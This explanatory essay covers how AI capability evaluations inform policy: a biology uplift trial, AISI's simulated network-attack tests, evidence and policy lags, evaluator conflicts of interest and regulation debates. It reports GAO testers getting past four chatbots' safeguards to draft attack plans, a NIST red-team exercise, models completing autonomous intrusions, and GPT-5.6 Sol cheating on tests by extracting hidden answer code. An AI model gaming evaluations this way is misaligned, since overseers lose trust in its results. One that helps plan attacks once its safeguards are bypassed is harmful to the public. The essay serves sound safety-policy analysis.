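The closest experiment so far to Righetti's ideal is a trial that he helped to lead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to one that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks were harmless but modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

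The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis only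 after they saw how few people succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a measure they had fixed in advance.

The trial was too small to be conclusive because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

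Even if AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have found no significant difference 64% of the time. If AI had no effect at all, it would have found none about 95% of the time. The result is therefore about two-thirds as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it had no effect. An official who had thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The exact counts are slightly stronger evidence against a large effect, while the combined analysis is some evidence for a small one. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

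People on both sides can reasonably keep their views. A sceptic can point out that eight weeks with the best models of the time were not enough for beginners to complete the work, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Someone more worried can answer that the AI group got further at almost every stage, that 40% of its members never showed a model a picture of what they were doing, and that the models are now out of date. Hong and colleagues advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Even a large effect would therefore not have shown that beginners could make a weapon with AI help.

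### A network attack that gave a clear answer

AISI got a much clearer result from The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones to see how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

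Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

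AISI's ten attempts were enough to show that a model could complete the task, because that takes only one genuine success. AISI didn't need a control group, since no earlier model had ever finished and nobody gets through 32 linked steps by luck. Ten more attempts would show more precisely how often Mythos Preview succeeds, but they could not overturn the finding that it can. Hong and colleagues needed far more than ten participants, and had 153, because they wanted to know how much AI changes what people achieve. They had to measure a difference between two groups whose members varied in skill and in how well they used the models.

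AISI reached the clear but narrow conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The test also did not show how much the model would help a human criminal, a question Hong and colleagues tried to answer for biology. A sceptic could therefore accept all the figures in AISI's report and still doubt that real attacks would become more common.

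### How a benchmark loses its meaning

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models all score near the top. In biology this was already happening in 2024. LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory research, came out that July. By September a new OpenAI model had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that experts scored with internet access. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (2025) pointed out that the developer of a model with such scores can no longer call it safe on the ground that it is unable to do harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards work, even though the scores do not mean that the model is dangerous.

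AISI ran into the same problem with its short cyber tasks. To keep results comparable over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI admits that this low limit understates what models can do. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail, and a model twice as good would hardly score any higher.

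Within months, a high score on The Last Ones also did little to distinguish one leading model from another. The Decoder reported in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the test. It was still useful for tracking weaker models, including open-weight ones.

AISI spent five months on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, whose network has much stronger defences and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the simulation "was solved the first time we used it". Two newer OpenAI models took control of the simulated company's research systems in every run they completed.

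| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulation | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
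| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while both Astra models reached the maximum success rate. The Last Ones would have been too easy to show this large difference. Because neither Astra model can score higher on Zero Energy, AISI can tell them apart only by other measures, such as time and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

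AISI calls these results a floor, because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. But other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on its machines but nobody responding to alarms, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. In September the testing company Irregular had reported, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, since the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but an official who sees only the headlines could easily think that one must be wrong.

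### What makes a result usable

Part of the remedy is to agree on what a result would mean before anyone sees it. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that testers can measure fairly easily, that is clearly connected to the threat, and that leaves experts little room to argue over whether a model has crossed it. Disagreements do less harm while a test is being designed than after the result is in, when each side knows which interpretation suits it. Hong and colleagues had fixed their main measure in advance, but there was no agreement on how much extra success among beginners would count as dangerous.

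A published score should also come with enough detail for others to interpret it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists these details, including the exact version of the model, the tools and computing budget it had, and the people or systems the testers compared it with. Such details can change the conclusion. For example, someone told only that Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower would not know that the finding applied to one version of the model. Records of partial progress also help, because a model that stalls at step 30 calls for more urgent preparation than one that stalls at step 3.

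The effect of an unclear test result depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast Righetti, who assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. An inconclusive study like the biology trial would leave a model on the market under the first rule and could keep it off under the second. Righetti supports the first rule with the argument that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of the second rule point out that other high-risk industries already have to show that their products are safe. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right, capability tests alone could never show that a model is safe, and developers would also need to show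 that their safeguards and monitoring work.

How strong a test result has to be depends on what an official means to do with it. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet and to deal with security flaws within hours instead of days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he acknowledged that the advice was not new and said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. His advice didn't depend on such proof, since most of these precautions are worth taking against human attackers anyway. To justify keeping a model off the market, an official would want to know how it fares against a network with security staff on duty and how often criminals would get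 past its safeguards, neither of which AISI's test measured.

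## Whether results arrive in time

An official can use a test result only if it reaches her before she has to decide. The evidence lag is the time from when a system first exists until she has a usable result about it. In that time someone has to design the test, get access to the system, run the test, analyse the outcome, clear the findings for release and publish them. If she then needs a new law, a policy lag follows while legislators draft and pass a bill and wait for it to take effect.

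### Where the months go

Running the test can be the shortest step. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, to look into how people could misuse AI products that anyone can buy. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and that investigators tested four products in the spring, needing less than 12 hours with each. According to MeriTalk, GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. The project therefore took about eleven months to reach the public, including less than two days of testing.

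GAO ran the tests without the companies' knowledge. It chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used, and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. All four put up some resistance, such as refusing requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to make attack plans. After checking the plans with experts and site visits, they judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some of the errors they found, including inaccurate maps and an attack date on which no event was scheduled. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

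These results are good evidence that, in the spring of 2026, determined people could get past the safeguards of all four products, since one success with each is enough to show that. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody could use them to rank the products. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the results with what people could do without AI, so the tests did not measure uplift. GAO accepted that this comparison would be useful but said it was outside the audit's scope.

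By the time the report came out, all four companies said their products had improved. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, though GAO did not verify this. Hassan plans a hearing soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027, more than half a year after the tests. The findings about particular products may be out of date by then. The broader finding that persistent testers can get past safeguards should hold for longer, since AISI had reached the same conclusion about every system it tested by the end of 2025.

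The biology trial's results came out about six months after its laboratory work ended. Other results are never cleared for publication. In October 2024 about 40 researchers found 139 new ways round the safeguards of several AI systems during a two-day exercise organised under a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported in 2025 that the finished study of the exercise was still unpublished. People familiar with the matter had told the magazine WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment.

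AISI can work much faster because it has a permanent team and early access to some models, including Claude Mythos Preview. It had no early access to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, but it still published its test results before the end of July.

Legislation usually takes longer than any of these tests. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect a year after it was introduced, which is quick for legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

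| Case | Main dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | Laboratory work June to August 2025; published February 2026 | About 6 months from the end of the work to publication |
| GAO's covert tests | Audit began December 2025; tests in spring 2026; report dated 16 October and released 18 November | About 11 months from start to release, including 33 days after the report's date |
| AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before deployment; first results April 2026; newer version May 2026 | About a month between the two sets of results |
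| AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 | Model released June 2026; results out before the end of July | Less than 2 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025; signed September 2025; in effect January 2026 | About 12 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021; Act in force August 2024; duties from August 2025 | 52 months |

### How soon everyone has the capability

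A government's time to act starts at the first detectable sign of a capability and ends when many people can use it. If the capability first appears in a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, the end depends largely on when an open-weight model with the same capability is released.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. For hacking skills alone, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch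 AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

By the time the biology trial's results showed how much mid-2025 models had helped beginners, a model of about the same general ability was free to download. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models when the trial began, scores 147.3 on Epoch's index. In January 2026, shortly before the results came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148.2. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the index does not measure biological skill specifically.

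A six-month study like this one, followed by a law that took as long as SB 53, would take a year and a half in total. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match what the best models could do. A new law is therefore too slow a response to a particular model, and a government that wants to act on such a result needs to have the legal power already. It can also gain time by testing models before release, while only the developer has them.

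### How much models change during a delay

METR and AISI both track progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need for them. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L months.

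AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks has doubled about every four months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2 (2^(1/4)) during a 30-day review of a new model, about 2.8 during a six-month lag, and 8 during the year that SB 53 took. For the 52 months of the AI Act, the same formula gives a factor of more than 8,000, which is not credible because it depends on one short trend holding for over four years.

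A longer horizon makes a model more dangerous if it crosses a level at which the model can do something harmful, so a model whose horizon is 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. Suppose the tested model can manage tasks of 10 hours, and six months later the best models can manage about 28 hours. An official who relies on the old result will be wrong about a damaging attack that would take an expert 20 hours, but still right about one that would take 100 hours. AISI says that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems in the real world. The formula also doesn't cover biology, because it is based on software and hacking tasks.

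The same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the task length doubles. The best current models are well past 30 minutes, so this mainly casts doubt on comparisons with older models.

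The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that is nearly five months of progress, far more than a model gains during a 30-day review.

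The doubling time may change. In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If the pace keeps increasing, capabilities will advance further during each month of delay than they do now.

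### When the tests fall behind

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve has to extend past the longest tasks, where there are no data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

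New tasks help, but they can change earlier results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, by 55%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. An official who had relied on the earlier figure for GPT-5 would have underestimated the model. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

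AISI had the same difficulty with its estimates of hacking skill. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, and a UK government press release repeated the figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. Someone planning for a six-month lag would have expected horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.7 using the November figure, or 2.4 using the February one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

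Leaving out any one of the models behind the February estimate moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks were a bigger problem, because even the longest would take an expert only 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long ones on every attempt, almost matching Mythos Preview. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### Ways to shorten the delay

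A standing test team saves much of the time otherwise spent designing tests and arranging access to models. AISI has been testing models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, government scientists test unreleased models under a programme that the Trump administration extended to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part voluntarily. Such teams can run automated tests within days of getting a model, but an uplift study takes longer. Even if researchers kept a laboratory and a study plan ready for each new generation of models, the participants would still need weeks to do the work.

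Pre-release access also depends on the developer's cooperation. Z.ai could put GLM-5.2 online without asking officials in London or Washington. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review did not appear to cover open models.

Another remedy is to build tests before anyone needs them, but AISI found with Zero Energy that it is hard to build them early enough. At a four-month doubling time, horizons grow about 2.4 times in the five months that AISI spent building it, so a test that is only slightly too hard for current models when work begins will be too easy when it is finished. Longer tests also take more work to calibrate, because people have to be timed doing them. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of expert time, and AISI has few such timings even for its existing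 long tasks. It is now adding active defences to its simulations, which would make them harder and more realistic.

Officials could also watch for early-warning signs, such as partial success on a task that no model can yet finish. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got halfway through The Last Ones on average, about two months before AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it. A government that treated the halfway point as a warning would have had those two months to prepare, which is enough time for a company to tighten its monitoring or for an agency to send advice to hospitals and power companies, but far too little for legislation.

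Forecasts take even less time, since an official can use one before the system exists, but they can be badly wrong. One research team tested how well models do when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team predicted that models could manage tasks of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team later estimated that GPT-6 Astra could probably already manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. Progress was faster than either this forecast or AISI's eight-month trend suggested. Ramez Naam argues below that other forecasts overestimated it. A forecast is therefore most useful for deciding on preparations that are worth making even if it is wrong by a year or two.

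*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for starting earlier still. It points out that a dangerous model already exists inside the company by the time anyone tests it for release, so somebody could steal it or release it by accident. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development. This would prevent some harms that a release test comes too late to stop. But officials would have no model to test at that stage, so they would have to rely on forecasts and results from earlier models, and might forbid useful systems that would have turned out to be harmless.

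### The case that there is still time

Technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. It relies on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work, which is much messier than a test. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If dangerous work is similar, a six-month lag matters less than that trend implies.

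Some of METR's own results support Naam's view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. But hacking may be closer to coding than to research, because an attacker, including a model making repeated attempts, can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Naam's evidence is therefore more reassuring about AI that does research by itself than about cyberattacks.

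Open-weight models may also be further behind than the headline figures suggest. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for, and that the comparison leaves out some of the strongest closed models because companies do not release them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It is also unclear whether the gap is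 closing, since AISI's figure for hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch's general figure grew from three months to four.

People who want to do harm also need time to overcome practical obstacles outside the model, so severe harm may come well after the model becomes available, or never. Openness can help defenders too. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per release. Delays that used to protect people can therefore shrink as models improve.

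Waiting is easiest to defend when the developer keeps control of the model. The companies in GAO's audit could still strengthen their safeguards months after the tests, so a late result could reduce the risk from then on. With an open-weight model, the same result would have come too late for the developer to strengthen the safeguards.

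## Who holds the evidence and who must disclose it

AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, choose which results to publish, and decide which outsiders may test a model before its release. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported that Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence complained at one of its workshops that companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Government testers do not always publish their results either, and the US testing centre stopped publishing its results in 2026.

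*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for their measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

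### How outside testers depend on the companies

Developers do invite outsiders to assess their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can, "where appropriate", help to confirm a developer's claims and add independence and expertise. The developer usually decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it good access for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, including to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two sides informally understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation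 as robust formal oversight.

The same evaluation produced three very different figures, and a developer could have published any one of them alone without stating anything false. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR put the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three and said none was a robust measurement.

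Companies also control how long outsiders have to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

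Testers have conflicts of interest even when nobody pays them for a verdict. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close friends or partners at AI companies or share a building with company employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that its need for good relations affected the design of the project, which offered companies a "silent exit". The public version also leaves out some supporting details without marking the omissions.

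SecureBio tries to limit such pressure with published rules. It sometimes asks a company to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. A developer sees the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private, so that it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others. Anyone can hold SecureBio to these rules, which is an advantage over an informal understanding. But a company can still refuse access to a tester who insists on them.

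Giving evaluators closer access can create new conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

Testers can avoid depending on a developer by testing models that anyone can download. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", while its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships. But tests that start after a model's public release come too late to inform the decision to release it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund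 for assessments. This would make testers less dependent on any one company, but the industry would still have influence over the money because the plan has the Frontier Model Forum start the fund.

A finding can be right even when the tester has a conflict of interest. If a tester has reason to please a company but still reports a danger, that report deserves more weight than a reassuring one from the same tester. Charities that fund testers may have their own views about AI risk, so an official should ask about those too.

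### Why a reassuring report can mean little

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and would impose conditions on its release if she thought the chance was above 5%. As in the earlier example, a test comes out positive for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. If the developer commits in advance to run this test once and publish the result, a negative result lowers her estimate to 2.7%, and she imposes no conditions.

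The developer could also run three independent tests of this kind and publish only a clean one. A dangerous model would produce at least one clean result 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a harmless model 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). The published result therefore only halves the odds of danger and leaves her estimate at 5.2%, just above her threshold. If the developer ran ten tests, her estimate should fall only to 9%. In practice tests overlap, so a dangerous model that fails one is likely to fail others, and extra attempts would help the developer less than this. But an official who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran cannot tell how far a clean result should lower her estimate.

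A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. If the official knows that the developer ran one test and would have published a clean result, silence means the result was positive, and her estimate should rise to 31%. If she thinks there was only an even chance that the developer ran the test, her estimate should rise to 14%. A developer with a bad result therefore gains by leaving people unsure whether it tested at all. A duty to list every test would remove this advantage even if the details stayed secret.

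Researchers have proposed standard formats for reporting AI evaluations. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report what each chemical or biological test measures, how they ran the test and how the result affected their decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out important facts about the testers, such as their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

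### How much evidence a law should need

In 2024, after the debate over California's SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, available on Stanford RegLab's website. They accept that AI has risks and want companies to disclose more about how they design and develop it. But they point out that experts disagree about which risks matter most, when they will appear and who should deal with them. Legislators who pass a major law without understanding the risk could do more harm than good, so the researchers want "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence.

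On this position, legislators need strong evidence before passing any law that is expensive, hard to repeal and aimed at a danger they misunderstand, even if the danger is large.

Others want stronger evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep to current rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from future AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

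Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can stop people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A dangerous technology can also look safe if it has not yet failed badly. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes had led engineers to neglect warnings.

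They add that AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company positions it did not list. Readers of that article therefore could not take those positions into account, though an argument can be sound whatever its author's job. When many of the same people wrote about the subject again in 2025, they listed such ties.

Casper and colleagues' argument rests mainly on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such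 rules produce the missing knowledge.

They list 15 goals for regulation, none of which requires a government to decide first which risks are real:

- **Institutions:** a public institute to study risks and test systems.
- **Documentation:** registration of advanced models, basic information about them, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, reports on effects after release, and records of security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
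- **Accountability:** full documents for the authorities and redacted ones for the public, and a power for courts to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- **Other practices:** labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

Casper and colleagues then checked how many of these goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or part |
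|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare documents in the way the paper suggests. The counts cover laws and institutions from before the American state laws described below. They also weight all 15 goals equally, although an official would learn much less about biological weapons from labels on AI-generated pictures than from an independent assessment.

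The two camps want many of the same rules. In 2025, Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, and his co-authors proposed that governments encourage testing before release. Companies and testers would have to say whether the testers were paid, how long they had, and whether they could publish unfavourable results. The group also called for more public disclosure and for reporting of harm after release. Companies' terms of service often forbid researchers from trying to get past a model's safeguards, and the group wanted legal protection for those who do so in good faith.

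Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047. Its motto is "trust but verify", meaning that policymakers should rely on the companies' expertise but have someone else check their claims. It counts simulations, forecasts and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, along with harm already observed. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage. A government that accepted all these proposals would still have to decide how much proof it needs before it restricts a model.

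### Testing the tobacco and fossil-fuel parallels

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. They print three similar-sounding calls for more evidence with the subjects blacked out and ask the reader to guess who made them. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change in 1990.

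In the debates over tobacco and climate change, companies knew more than they admitted. By the 1950s independent studies had found strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Exxon's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

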